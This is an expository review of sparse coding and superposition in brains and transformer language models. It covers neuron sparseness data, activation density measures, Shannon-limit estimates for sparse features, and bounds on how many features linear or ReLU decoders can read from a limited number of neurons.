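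Willmore and colleagues found no increase in lifetime sparseness from V1 through V2 to V4 in macaques, though one might expect an increase if the brain maximised sparseness. Firing rates during a difficult visual task were also higher than theoretical estimates of what the brain's energy supply allows. The responses followed roughly exponential distributions, which suggests that the neurons may instead maximise the information they transmit with a fixed amount of energy. The exponential has the highest entropy of all distributions of firing rates with the same mean, so such neurons would have an a of about 0.5 rather than a lower one. However, Rolls and colleagues found fewer very low rates in the temporal cortex than an exponential distribution predicts.

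Sparseness also varies widely between neurons, which an average doesn't show. In *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex*, Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson (2009) found that 12 of 89 neurons in anaesthetised ferrets responded to fewer than 5 percent of natural images, while half responded to more than 25 percent. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) trained artificial networks to predict the responses of individual neurons in macaque V1 and V4, then ran 1.2 million images through the networks. The neurons formed a continuum from very sparse to not sparse at all. Many of the less sparse neurons fired steadily even at a grey screen, and one kind of image feature raised their activity while another lowered it. A drop in such a neuron's firing therefore carries information that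 a count of active neurons leaves out.

Together, the recordings show that brains often use sparse codes, and that sparseness varies between areas and between neighbouring neurons. They do not support the claim that brains maximise sparseness.

### Activity in transformers

Most large language models are transformers. In a transformer, attention blocks move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward blocks process each position separately. Each feed-forward block contains a wide layer of neurons, and researchers who measure density in transformers usually measure it in these neurons.

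Li, You and colleagues (2022) reported in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that few of the neurons in the MLP layers of trained transformers are active at once. In T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 neurons in each of these layers, a position in the text activated 3 percent of a layer's neurons on average, or about 92. In ViT-B/16, an image model, the figure was 6.3 percent. Both networks used a ReLU, and a neuron counted as active if its output was above zero. Before training, about half of the neurons were active, because random weights produce positive and negative sums equally often. The low density after training did not come from dead neurons, since every neuron in the first layer of T5-Base was active on some inputs, although 93.5 percent of them were active on less than a tenth.

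A low density is weak evidence about what the neurons represent. To test whether the sparsity was a sign that the networks had learned rare, meaningful features, Li and colleagues trained the image model with random labels. Fewer than 10 percent of the neurons in each layer were active. Training on images of random noise did not remove the sparsity either. The researchers suspect that it comes from the training process itself, and showed in a simplified model that the first training steps tend to push activity down.

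Recent measurements on networks of this type give somewhat higher densities. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined two language models with a squared ReLU, which squares positive values and sets the rest to zero. In Nemotron-H-8B, which has eight billion parameters, 92.7 percent of the values were exactly zero, so the density was 7.3 percent. In the other model, which has 162 million parameters, the density fell from about 50 percent at the start of training to 18 percent.

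Most current language models don't use a ReLU, though. *Prox* (2026) describes a design called SwiGLU as the most widely adopted variant in modern models, including Qwen3 and Llama-3. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, u and z, and its activity is

u × SiLU(z), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The SiLU function resembles a ReLU but has no flat part. Its value is −0.27 at z = −1 and −0.03 at z = −5, and it is exactly zero only at z = 0. If "active" means "not zero", practically every neuron that uses SiLU is always active.

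We can choose a higher threshold, but then the density depends on the choice. Suppose the values of z in a layer follow a standard normal distribution. A ReLU would leave half of them above zero. With SiLU, 84 percent of the outputs exceed 0.1 in magnitude, and 31 percent exceed 0.3.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measure how many neurons a model can do without, rather than setting a fixed threshold. For each input, they keep the largest activations and set the rest to zero. Their "critical sparsity" is the highest proportion of zeros at which the model retains at least 99 percent of its accuracy. In LLaDA-8B, which generates all positions of a text together over several passes, it averaged 68 percent over ten sets of test questions, so the model needed about a third of its neurons at a time.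 A Llama model of the same size tolerated fewer zeros, and larger models generally tolerated more.

Even this density depends on the test used. In LLaDA-8B, critical sparsity ranged from 51 percent on one test to 83 percent on another. Critical sparsity also measures something different from the count of zeros in a ReLU layer, much as the number of strong responses in V1 differs from the number that a decoder needs. We therefore cannot conclude from the figures of 7.3 percent for Nemotron and about 32 percent for LLaDA that one has a sparser code than the other.

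How dense a code is also depends on what counts as a layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward block consists of many separate networks, called experts, and only a few of them process a given position. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts at each position. If we count all the experts in a block as one layer, at most one neuron in sixteen can be active at a time, whatever the activation function.

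### Why density depends on the axes

A transformer passes information between its blocks along the residual stream, a list of numbers that each block reads and adds its output to. No function such as ReLU acts on these numbers one by one, so we could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights that read from and write to it, and the network would compute essentially the same thing.

Such a rotation can change the density. In two dimensions, the activity (1, 0) has one active unit out of two, and its a is 0.5. Rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (0.71, 0.71), with two active units and an a of 1. The density of a residual stream is therefore undefined until someone chooses the axes. One option is to use the individual numbers in the stream as the axes, but the only reason *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives to expect features to line up with them is quirks of the optimisation method.

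Another choice is to use the directions an SAE has learned and count the active latents. The measured density then depends partly on the SAE's training, and some latents are active on almost every input.

### How many neurons it takes to read a feature

Density measures how many neurons are active, but not how many are needed to read a particular feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* studies this with k-sparse probes, which are linear readouts that can use at most k neurons. The researchers trained these probes to detect more than 100 features, such as whether a text is in French or whether a word is a verb, in seven language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For small k, they could prove they had found the best set of neurons. For larger k, there were too many combinations to do this, so they started with many neurons and repeatedly discarded those with the smallest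 weights.

In early layers, detecting a feature such as the phrase "social security" took a combination of several neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. In middle layers, a single neuron was often enough to detect a broader property, such as whether a text is Python code. Features needed fewer neurons on average in larger models. As models grew, some features acquired a neuron of their own, others split into more specific features, and many did not change.

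A probe can detect a feature from fewer neurons than take part in representing it. In the four-neuron layer at the start, two neurons respond to French text, but a probe needs only the first.

A successful probe with k = 1 also does not show that a neuron is monosemantic. Suppose a neuron is active for French text, which makes up 10 percent of the test data, and for an unrelated feature that occurs in 0.1 percent. As a detector of French, the neuron finds every French text, and about 99 percent of the texts it flags are French. To notice the second feature, we would have to examine the rare errors or test the neuron on data in which that feature is common.

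The choice of comparison texts can mislead in another way. A probe trained to tell politicians' names from random words may pick a neuron that responds to people's names in general. If it is trained to tell them only from other people's names, it may pick a neuron that responds to anything political. For such reasons, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes its middle-layer neurons only as "seemingly" monosemantic.

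## The Shannon limit for sparse inputs

Information theory sets a minimum for the number of neurons a layer needs. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can store messages without loss in fewer bits, on average, than the entropy of their source. He also proved that codes for long messages can come as close to this limit as we like. Marshall and Kirchner used this result to estimate the smallest number of neurons per feature when the features are sparse.

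### Neurons per feature

Suppose that each of n features is inactive with probability S, independently of the others, and that an active feature takes a random value that needs H bits to write down. To describe an input, we have to state which features are active and then give the value of each active one. Stating whether a feature is active takes

h(S) = −S log₂ S − (1 − S) log₂(1 − S)

bits on average, a quantity called the binary entropy. The value takes another (1 − S)H bits on average, because inactive features don't need one. The entropy of the whole input is therefore n × [h(S) + (1 − S)H] bits. If each neuron can also hold H bits, then m neurons hold mH bits, and lossless storage requires the ratio m/n to be at least

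R = 1 − S + h(S)/H.

With 1,000 features, a sparsity of 0.99 and 16-bit values, about ten features are active at a time. It takes 81 bits to identify them and 160 bits to give their values, and the total of 241 bits fits into about fifteen 16-bit neurons. Some inputs need more than this average. For example, an input with 13 active features would take about nineteen neurons. A real layer would need some spare capacity for such inputs, but the proportion of spare capacity needed shrinks as the number of features grows.

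| Feature sparsity S | 1 − S | R with 16 bits | R with 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 |

Marshall and Kirchner say that R is approximately 1 − S when H is 16 or 32. The approximation works for moderately rare features but gets worse as they become rarer. When H is 16 and the sparsity S is 0.99, R is 50 percent higher than 1 − S. If each feature is active on one input in 24,000, identifying the active features takes as many bits as giving their values at 16 bits each.

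The formula assumes that features are independent. When features tend to occur together or exclude one another, the input has less entropy and a layer can represent it with fewer neurons. For example, if the 1,000 features came in 500 pairs whose members always appeared together, stating which were active would take 40 bits instead of 81.

It also assumes that the layer preserves every value exactly, which takes many bits. Suppose that active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we round them to sixteen levels, or 4 bits. The input then takes 121 bits to describe instead of 241, so about eight neurons are enough. The mean squared error of the rounded values is only 1/256 of their variance. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats a layer in this way, using rate-distortion theory, a part of Shannon's theory. This theory gives the minimum information that the layer must pass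 on for each level of error acceptable in the task. The limit is then a curve, and R is its endpoint at zero error.

### The comparison with the toy model

Marshall and Kirchner tested whether networks can learn a nearly optimal code by comparing R with data from Elhage and colleagues, who had trained a toy model with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons. The model adds up feature directions to get the neurons' activity and reads the features back with a ReLU decoder.

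Elhage and colleagues measured how many dimensions the model used per feature. A feature that the model has learned has a direction of length close to 1, and one that it ignores has a direction of length close to 0. The sum of the squared lengths is therefore roughly the number of learned features, and the number of dimensions per learned feature is

D* = m / (‖w₁‖² + … + ‖wₙ‖²).

As features become rarer, D* and R fall in much the same way, and Marshall and Kirchner call the fit good. The main departures are at D* = 1 and D* = 1/2, which Elhage and colleagues describe as "sticky" because D* stays there while the sparsity changes. At 1/2, the features form antipodal pairs, where two features point in exactly opposite directions and share a single dimension. Marshall and Kirchner interpret these arrangements as robust but suboptimal codes.

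But the two curves measure different things. R is the number of neurons per feature needed to store all the features, while D* counts only the features the model has learned. When D* is 1/2, the model has learned about 60 features and dropped the other 340. A code with 16-bit neurons could store all 400 features losslessly in 30 neurons only if the sparsity were at least about 0.94.

Applying the formula to the learned features alone doesn't solve this problem, because the model doesn't store those losslessly either. At a sparsity of 0.56, where R is 1/2, both members of an antipodal pair are active on 19 percent of inputs. On those inputs, the layer contains only the difference between their values, so no decoder can recover both. An optimal code would also use half a neuron per feature but would make no such errors, so the model can match the optimal ratio without using an optimal code.

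A different theory explains why the number of learned features rises with sparsity without assuming an optimal code. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the same toy model with 10,000 features. A feature that the model drops contributes a fixed error. A feature that it represents suffers interference, which increases with the number of active features and decreases with the number of neurons. The model represents a feature when this costs less than dropping it. If k features are active on average, the model starts to represent all n of them when the number of neurons reaches the order of

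k log(n/k).

One of their experiments used n = 10,000 and k = 50. With a natural logarithm, the expression gives about 265 neurons, although the theory determines this number only up to a constant factor. The formula for R gives 78 neurons for the same features with 16-bit values.

The unknown factor makes it hard to draw a conclusion from these two numbers, but the error is more informative. A lossless code has no error once it has enough neurons. In the toy model, the error above the critical width falls only in inverse proportion to the number of neurons, as Guo and colleagues predicted and observed. Adding neurons steadily reduces the interference, with no sudden switch to error-free decoding at any width.

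Dividing the expression of Guo and colleagues by n gives (1 − S) log(1/(1 − S)) dimensions per feature. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) uses the same quantity, taken from compressed sensing, to estimate what a layer can represent. At a sparsity of 0.99, it equals 0.046 with a natural logarithm, about three times R. Both this quantity and R fall towards zero as features become rarer, so a resemblance between R and the toy-model data is weak evidence for the theory behind R.

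Training in the toy model is meant to reduce squared error for a particular kind of encoder and decoder. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) showed in *The Persian Rug* that training does this well when there are many interchangeable features. They constructed a set of weights that is optimal among solutions treating all features alike, and trained models matched its error. They also argued that replacing the ReLU with any other function that acts on each output separately would reduce the error by at most a constant factor.

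These results concern a decoder that is much weaker than the one Shannon's theorem allows. As Cowsik and colleagues explain, each output of the toy model receives the value of its own feature plus the combined interference from the other features. The input fully determines this interference, so a more powerful decoder might be able to calculate and subtract it, but the toy model's decoder has to treat it as random noise. The trained model can therefore be close to the best possible for its decoder and still be far from the Shannon limit.

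### Why dimensions are not bits

R is a ratio of neurons to features only because the formula assumes that neurons are as precise as the values of the features. If a neuron holds B bits instead of H, the minimum number of neurons per feature is

[h(S) + (1 − S)H] / B.

With a sparsity of 0.99 and 16-bit values, this is 0.030 for 8-bit neurons and 0.0075 for 32-bit neurons. It approaches zero as the neurons become more precise.

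A single neuron with unlimited precision could hold the whole input. We can store the values 0.27 and 0.81 in one number by alternating their digits, which gives 0.2871. A decoder recovers the first value from the digits in odd positions and the second from those in even positions. The same method works for 1,000 features, or for values with any number of digits.

With limited precision the count is finite, as it was for the neuron with 21 distinguishable levels. For m neurons with activity between −A and A, and a decoder that can distinguish values δ apart, Shi and colleagues give the limit on the number N of different messages as

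log₂ N ≤ m log₂(1 + 2A/δ).

More precise neurons raise this limit, but they do not add to the m directions that can be at right angles.

When the features are always active, R and D* both equal 1, but for different reasons. According to the formula, 30 neurons can hold at most 30 features because they have no bits left for more. The toy model couldn't use extra bits to store more features, because its encoder only adds up weighted features and its decoder only adds up weighted activity and applies a ReLU, so neither can interleave digits or separate them again. The model stops at 30 features because another direction would overlap with the others, and features that are always active would then interfere all the time.

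One could test which account is right by rounding the neurons' activity to 8 bits during training while keeping 16-bit inputs. The formula would require twice as many neurons per feature. The theory of Guo and colleagues has no term for precision, and rounding errors of this size are usually small compared with interference, so on that account the number of learned features should hardly change.

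### Is an optimal code hard to interpret?

Marshall and Kirchner suspect that codes become harder to interpret as they approach the Shannon limit. In support, they describe a task for which no efficient decoder can recover the input from an optimal code, assuming that a well-known problem in cryptography is as hard as it seems. They acknowledge that nobody knows how hard the codes of typical networks are to decode.

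The network receives a prime number q, a base g and an exponent x, and must output gˣ modulo q, which is the remainder after dividing gˣ by q. With q = 11, g = 2 and x = 6, the power is 64 and the remainder is 9. The powers of g must produce every remainder from 1 to q − 1, so that each remainder belongs to exactly one exponent in that range.

Computing the remainder is fast even when the numbers have hundreds of digits, because repeated squaring reaches an enormous exponent in a few thousand multiplications. Finding the exponent from the remainder is the discrete logarithm problem. With q = 11 we can try all ten exponents. For suitably chosen large primes, nobody knows a method for ordinary computers that runs in time polynomial in the number of digits. Cryptographers believe the problem is hard in typical cases, not just the worst ones.

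Suppose a network performs this task and its final layer uses an optimal code. The layer has no capacity for anything the output doesn't require, so it contains the remainder but no other trace of the exponent. A fast decoder that could recover the exponent from the layer's activity could therefore be used to find the exponent for any remainder, which would solve the discrete logarithm problem. If that problem is hard, no such decoder can exist.

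The same reasoning applies to other functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. For instance, a network could encrypt its input with a public key. If the encryption protects every bit of the message, a decoder that recovered even one bit from the final layer would break it. Marshall and Kirchner think it very likely that a network could learn modular exponentiation with large numbers, but the argument only requires that some network can compute it.

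The argument works, but the difficulty comes from the task rather than the efficiency of the code. Adding two copies of every neuron in the final layer would make the code highly redundant, but recovering the exponent would be exactly as hard as before. The four-neuron binary code for sixteen coloured shapes has no redundancy, yet anyone can decode it with a sixteen-line table. An optimal code guarantees only that the layer contains no leftover information about the exponent, which may also be true of a wasteful code.

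It also matters that the network never needs the exponent again. Later layers have to extract any information they use with a limited number of weighted sums and activation functions, so the network's weights already contain a fast procedure for using it, although an analyst may find that procedure hard to identify. Encrypted information that no part of the network can decrypt affects the output only through its encrypted form.

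An analyst also doesn't usually need to recover the input from the activity, because they chose the input. They want to know what a layer represents and how the network uses it. If the final layer contains the remainder of gˣ in binary, saying so is a complete and fairly simple interpretation of that layer. The analyst can check it by running the network on many inputs, without solving a discrete logarithm.

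A better reason to expect an optimal code to be hard to interpret is that its activity would look random. A layer of on-off neurons with no redundancy uses all its patterns equally often, so its activity looks as random as the contents of a compressed file. An SAE or any other method that searches the activity for statistical structure would find at most the individual neurons, which need not stand for anything meaningful. The code could therefore be hard to interpret even if the rule for decoding it were simple. But this problem arises only in networks whose codes are close to the limit, and Marshall and Kirchner expect networks to keep some redundancy when they must handle noise.

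## Sparse features in too few neurons: interference and readout

The Shannon limit allows any decoder, however complicated, but the next layer of a network can only compute weighted sums of activity and apply a function such as a ReLU. Interference between overlapping directions therefore often matters more than the number of bits. The number of features a layer can usefully hold depends on how rare the features are and on which decoder reads them.

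### What the toy model learns

The toy model that Elhage and colleagues trained fits on one line. Its input x consists of n feature values, each of which is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions, turns these values into the activity of m neurons, h = Wx. The decoder measures the activity along each feature's direction, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a ReLU. The whole model is therefore

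x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between each xᵢ and xᵢ′, weighted by an importance that the experimenters assign to the feature. The bias can supply the average value of a feature that the model does not represent. When the model does represent a feature, a negative bias pushes small amounts of interference below zero, where the ReLU removes them.

Elhage and colleagues trained a model with five neurons on 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the model always learned the five most important features and ignored the rest, however rare the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was active on every input, but began to represent more than five as the features became rarer. The less important features shared dimensions first, in antipodal pairs, and the most important ones followed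 later. At higher sparsity, other arrangements replaced the pairs, and across their experiments the researchers found triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. A model with 80 features and 20 neurons behaved similarly.

This is clear evidence of superposition, but weaker evidence about single neurons. The toy model applies its ReLU to the output, not to the m neurons, so rotating all the feature directions together leaves its output unchanged, as in a residual stream. If the model represents more than m features, some neuron must respond to several of them, but how many a particular neuron responds to depends partly on the random starting weights.

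### Two features on one neuron

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each active independently with probability p and have the value 1 when active. They share one neuron with the directions +1 and −1, so its activity is h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). The best linear decoder estimates them as p + h/2 and p − h/2.

| f₁, f₂ | Probability | h | ReLU decoder | Best linear decoder |
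|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | p, p |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | p + ½, p − ½ |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | p − ½, p + ½ |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | p, p |

The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are active, so its mean squared error is p² per feature. The linear decoder is slightly wrong even when neither feature is active and badly wrong when one is. Its mean squared error per feature is p(1 − p)/2, half the feature's variance.

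R² is the share of a feature's variance that a decoder accounts for. For the ReLU decoder it is 1 − p/(1 − p), or 0.99 when p is 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer. For a linear decoder it is at most 1/2, because the two features contribute equally to the variance of h and scaling h does not separate them. Someone who tested this neuron with a linear probe might conclude that the layer represents the feature poorly, although a ReLU decoder can recover it almost perfectly.

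The alternative to sharing is to give the neuron to one feature and ignore the other. If the decoder always outputs 0 for the ignored feature, the total error is p, compared with 2p² for the shared neuron, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. If the decoder instead outputs the ignored feature's average value, the error is p(1 − p), and sharing is better only when p is below 1/3. Sharing is clearly better for rare features because the error from collisions is proportional to p², while the error from ignoring a feature is roughly proportional to p.

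In a version without biases, the two features can instead end up with the same direction when both are common and important, according to a calculation by Tom McGrath that Shi and colleagues describe. The neuron then represents their sum, and the decoder gives each feature half of it.

A single neuron can encode both features without collisions. If the directions were +1 and +2, the four combinations would give h = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a lookup table could recover both features every time. But the first feature is active when h is 1 or 3 and inactive when h is 0 or 2, and no weighted sum followed by a ReLU can produce that pattern. The neuron therefore holds information that the decoder can't extract, as with the interleaved digits in the previous section.

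### How much overlap is unavoidable

With more features and neurons, we can no longer list every case, but we can limit how well any set of directions can do. Suppose n directions of length 1 lie in m dimensions. The Welch bound, published in 1974, states that some pair must satisfy

|wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

For n = 1,000 directions in m = 100 dimensions, the right-hand side is about 0.095. The bound comes from the matrix of all dot products, WᵀW. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero, so the squares of the eigenvalues add up to at least n²/m, and this sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix. In the example, that sum is at least 10,000, and the diagonal accounts for 1,000 of it. The other 999,000 entries account for at least 9,000, so the average squared overlap is at least 0.009, and the largest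 overlap is at least the square root of that average, about 0.095.

The three colour directions at 120 degrees meet the bound exactly, since it equals 1/2 for three directions in a plane. Most sets of directions do worse. If we draw the 1,000 directions at random, a typical overlap is about 0.1, close to the minimum, but the worst of the half-million pairs overlaps by about 0.45.

Shi and colleagues also give a limit on linear decoders that generalises the two-feature example. If n features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a linear decoder reading m neurons can account for at most m/n of their variance on average, however rare the features are. The limit is 50 percent for two features in one neuron and 10 percent for 1,000 features in 100 neurons.

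R² is a harsh measure for rare features, and a low R² doesn't rule out accurate detection. Suppose that 10,000 neurons represent a million on-off features along random directions and ten features are active at a time. A linear decoder can account for at most 1 percent of the variance. But if we measure the activity along a feature's direction, we get about 1 when the feature is active and about 0 when it isn't, with interference of around 0.03 in both cases. With a threshold of 0.5, we would almost never misclassify the feature. R² is low because the variance of such a rare feature is only 0.00001, so even slight interference swamps it. Results about linear readouts can therefore seem to conflict when one concerns the share of variance explained and another the size of the largest error.

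### When sharing a dimension pays

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe a network as dividing its dimensions among its features. Each feature's share is its feature capacity, which is 0 if the network does not represent the feature. The capacities of all features add up to at most m, the number of dimensions. Each feature has a capacity of 1/2 in an antipodal pair, 2/3 in a triangle, 3/4 in a tetrahedron and 2/5 in a pentagon. In each case, the capacities add up to the number of dimensions the features occupy.

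When a network allocates its capacity optimally, a small increase in capacity would reduce the error equally for every feature that shares a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension to itself if the last increment of capacity still reduces the error by more than this shared amount, and it gets no capacity if even the first increment would reduce the error by less. Features share dimensions only if returns diminish, so that the first half of a dimension reduces the error more than the second half. If returns increase, the best allocation gives each feature either a full dimension or nothing.

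To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a model whose neurons square their inputs. The features xᵢ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct output is the single number Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the model adds up the results and a constant. Its expected squared error, with the best constant, is

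(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴, which is high for a quantity that is usually near zero and occasionally large. The first sum is the error from giving features the wrong weight. The second is the interference from overlapping directions, which add products such as x₁x₂ to an output that should contain only squares. When kurtosis is high, correct weights matter more relative to interference.

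In the best solution, features share dimensions if their importance lies between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, where κ is the kurtosis of the features and λ depends on how many dimensions are available. More important features each have their own dimension, and less important ones have none. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, no importance lies between the two limits, so sharing never helps. With a kurtosis of 5, the upper limit is twice the lower one, and with a kurtosis of 100 it is about fifty times as high.

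Sparsity raises a feature's kurtosis, but how sparse the feature must be to exceed the threshold of 3 depends on how its active values are distributed. A feature that is +1 or −1 when active and 0 otherwise has a kurtosis of 1/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 1/3. If its active values follow a normal distribution, the kurtosis is 3/p, which exceeds 3 for any p below 1. The threshold is also specific to this model, which computes a sum of squares instead of reconstructing its input. The model's shared directions form one large group, whereas those in the ReLU model form small polygons.

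### How many neurons each decoder needs

Training chooses the directions in these models. We can also ask how many neurons would be enough if someone chose the best possible directions and decoder. The answer depends on the type of decoder and on whether it has to cope with every combination of k active features or only with nearly all of them. Leaving out constant factors, the widths are:

| Decoder | Combinations covered | Error allowed | Neurons |
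|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | all | up to ε | k² log n |
| One linear map | nearly all | up to ε | k log n |
| Sparse optimisation | all | none | k log(n/k) |

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, studied linear maps that must cover every combination. They require a fixed set of linear probes to recover every feature to within ε whenever at most k features are active, with any values between −1 and 1. Their construction represents the features along random directions and reads each one along its own direction. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, then k active features cannot disturb a reading by more than ε, even if all the interference has the same sign. A suitable set of directions exists once the number of neurons reaches about

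4k² ln(n) / ε².

For a million features with ten active at a time and ε = 1/2, the requirement is about 22,000 neurons. A billion features would require only 33,000, but doubling the number of active features, with the total still at a million, would raise this to 88,000.

Choosing the directions more carefully cannot reduce the number of neurons much. Garg and colleagues prove that at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(n/k) neurons are necessary for fixed ε < 1/2 and n > 5k³/ε². With too few neurons, every large enough group of features contains a pair in which one feature changes the reading of the other by more than ε/k. Such pairs are then so common that some feature has its reading changed this much by 2k others. At least k of them change it in the same direction, so an input that activates those k together produces an error above ε.

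The proof also covers decoders that read a feature along a different direction from the one that represents it, which can make a large difference for a given code. For example, features with directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) overlap, but probes along (1, −1) and (0, 1), respectively, read them without interference. Garg and colleagues construct codes in which all the feature directions point almost the same way and linear probes still work. Every feature in such a code has a capacity close to zero, so a feature with low capacity is not necessarily hard to read. These codes require long vectors. If all feature directions and probes have a length close to 1, each probe must nearly match its feature and different features must be nearly at right angles.

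A further theorem shows that, for on-off features, adding a bias and an activation function to each probe does not significantly increase the number of features either. A ReLU helped a great deal in the two-feature neuron, but that decoder still failed when both features were active, and the theorem applies only to probes that work for every combination.

A decoder can do much better by solving for all the features at once. Sparse optimisation, the main tool of compressed sensing, finds the feature values that reproduce the activity exactly and have the smallest total magnitude. This helps with the three colour directions, where the ReLU decoder gave only 1/2 each for red and green when both were present. Equal amounts of the three colours cancel, so red and green each at 1 + t and blue at t produce the same activity for any t. If values cannot be negative, the total is smallest when t =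 0, so the method correctly recovers red and green at 1 and no blue.

The example also shows that the method works only under certain conditions. If negative values were possible, it would return blue at −1, which has a smaller total magnitude than the correct answer. And no decoder can distinguish equal amounts of all three colours from no colour. Classical guarantees rule out such cases by requiring restricted isometry, the condition that any combination of up to 2k features produces an activity vector about as long as the vector of feature values. Two different inputs with k active features then cannot produce the same activity.

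Random directions meet this condition with high probability once the number of neurons reaches some constant times k log(n/k). For a million features with ten active, k log(n/k) is about 115 using the natural logarithm, so even a fairly large constant would keep the number of neurons far below 22,000. But the decoder must know the dictionary, and nobody has shown that the directions in trained networks satisfy the condition. Learning an unknown dictionary from activity is a separate problem, discussed in the next section.

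The two widths differ because a linear map has to use the same weights whichever features are active, so its probe for one feature must tolerate interference from the worst set of k other features. Sparse optimisation finds the few features active on a given input and only has to separate those. This takes many steps, whereas the next layer of a network has one. The linear width is therefore more relevant to what a layer can use immediately, and the smaller width to what an analyst might recover.

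### Most combinations are easier than the worst

A requirement to cover every combination is very strict. With a million features there are about 10⁵³ ways to choose ten, and a network will never meet most of them. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, instead fixes a set of active features, draws the directions at random, and asks how likely the linear readout is to fail. Without noise, the chance that any feature's error exceeds ε is at most δ if the number of neurons is at least

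(2k / ε²) ln(2n/δ).

With a million features, ten active, ε = 1/2 and a failure probability of 1 percent, this gives about 1,500 neurons instead of 22,000. Fewer neurons are enough because random overlaps are as often negative as positive and partly cancel, so the interference from k features typically grows like √k rather than like k, as it does in the worst case.

We can also solve the formulas for the number of features that can be active at once. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a common width in language models, with the same million features and tolerance, random directions would be enough for any four active features, or for nearly any set of 26. The proofs guarantee these numbers, and the true limits may be higher. Vompa tested the guarantee for nearly all sets with 40,000 simulated inputs per setting, using up to 4,096 features and 512 neurons. A slightly sharper version of the estimate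 predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare.

The theorems in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* show the same difference for the toy model's own decoder. In these theorems, each feature is either 0 or 1, and a reading is correct if ReLU(WᵀWx + b) is above zero for exactly the active features. One example has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, arranged so that every overlap is either 1/7 or −1/7, the smallest size the Welch bound allows.

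With three active features, an inactive feature receives at most 3/7 and an active one at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a threshold between these values always works. With four active features, an inactive feature and an active one can both receive 4/7, so no threshold works for every combination. The paper also shows an input with six active features that the decoder identifies correctly, because many overlaps cancel.

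In general, with such evenly spaced directions, the decoder can handle every combination of up to about √m/2 features when n is much larger than m. If each feature is active independently at random, it succeeds with high probability for up to the order of m/log n active features. This requires the directions to be spread almost evenly over the m dimensions, with no overlap larger than a small fraction of 1/log n. The worst-case limit means that k active features need on the order of k² neurons, which matches the result of Garg and colleagues. For random inputs, they need on the order of k log n neurons, which matches Vompa's result.

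Both results for typical inputs assume that features' directions are unrelated to which features occur together. A trained network can benefit from breaking this assumption. Features that rarely occur together can have opposite directions with little interference. Vompa gives "Christmas" and "December" as an example of features that can have similar directions because each makes the other more likely. Interference would be a problem for unusual combinations such as Christmas in July.

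### How much error sharing removes

Correctly identifying the active features does not determine the size of the remaining error. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved bounds on the error for a variant of the toy model that replaces the ReLU with a power tᑫ, where q is an odd number such as 3. In this variant, feature values are equally likely to be positive or negative, and there is no bias. Like the ReLU with a negative bias, a power suppresses small interference, since 0.1³ is 0.001.

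Their bounds are on how much the model reduces the error compared with always outputting zero. Without superposition, the reduction is of order pm. With superposition, it can reach order pmᑫ if there are more than mᑫ features and each is active with probability at most about 1/mᑫ. For q = 3 and ten neurons, the condition requires more than 1,000 features, each active on at most about one input in a thousand, and the reduction could then be 100 times as large as without superposition, up to a constant factor. When q = 1, the model is linear and superposition gives no improvement.

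A large reduction in error can still leave most of it, because the initial error is proportional to pn. If n is much larger than mᑫ, the best shared code removes only a small part of that error. For more common features, the upper and lower bounds no longer agree. Numerical experiments with 10 and 15 neurons and 6,000 features matched the theory for very rare features but were inconclusive for more common ones.

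For the original model with a ReLU, the most detailed account comes from Guo and colleagues, whose work gave the critical width of order k log(n/k) in the previous section. It is an approximation that they checked against trained models, not a theorem. They treat the interference on a feature as normally distributed noise whose variance is the smallest that the Welch bound allows. In their experiments active features took values between 0 and 2. Ignoring a feature then costs about 4p/3, and representing it costs about

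(2p/3) × (k/m) × ln(n/k)

in a model that represents all the features. The two costs are equal when m is half of k ln(n/k), or about 130 neurons for 10,000 features with 50 active. This can only be a rough guide, because the second formula is accurate only well above the critical width.

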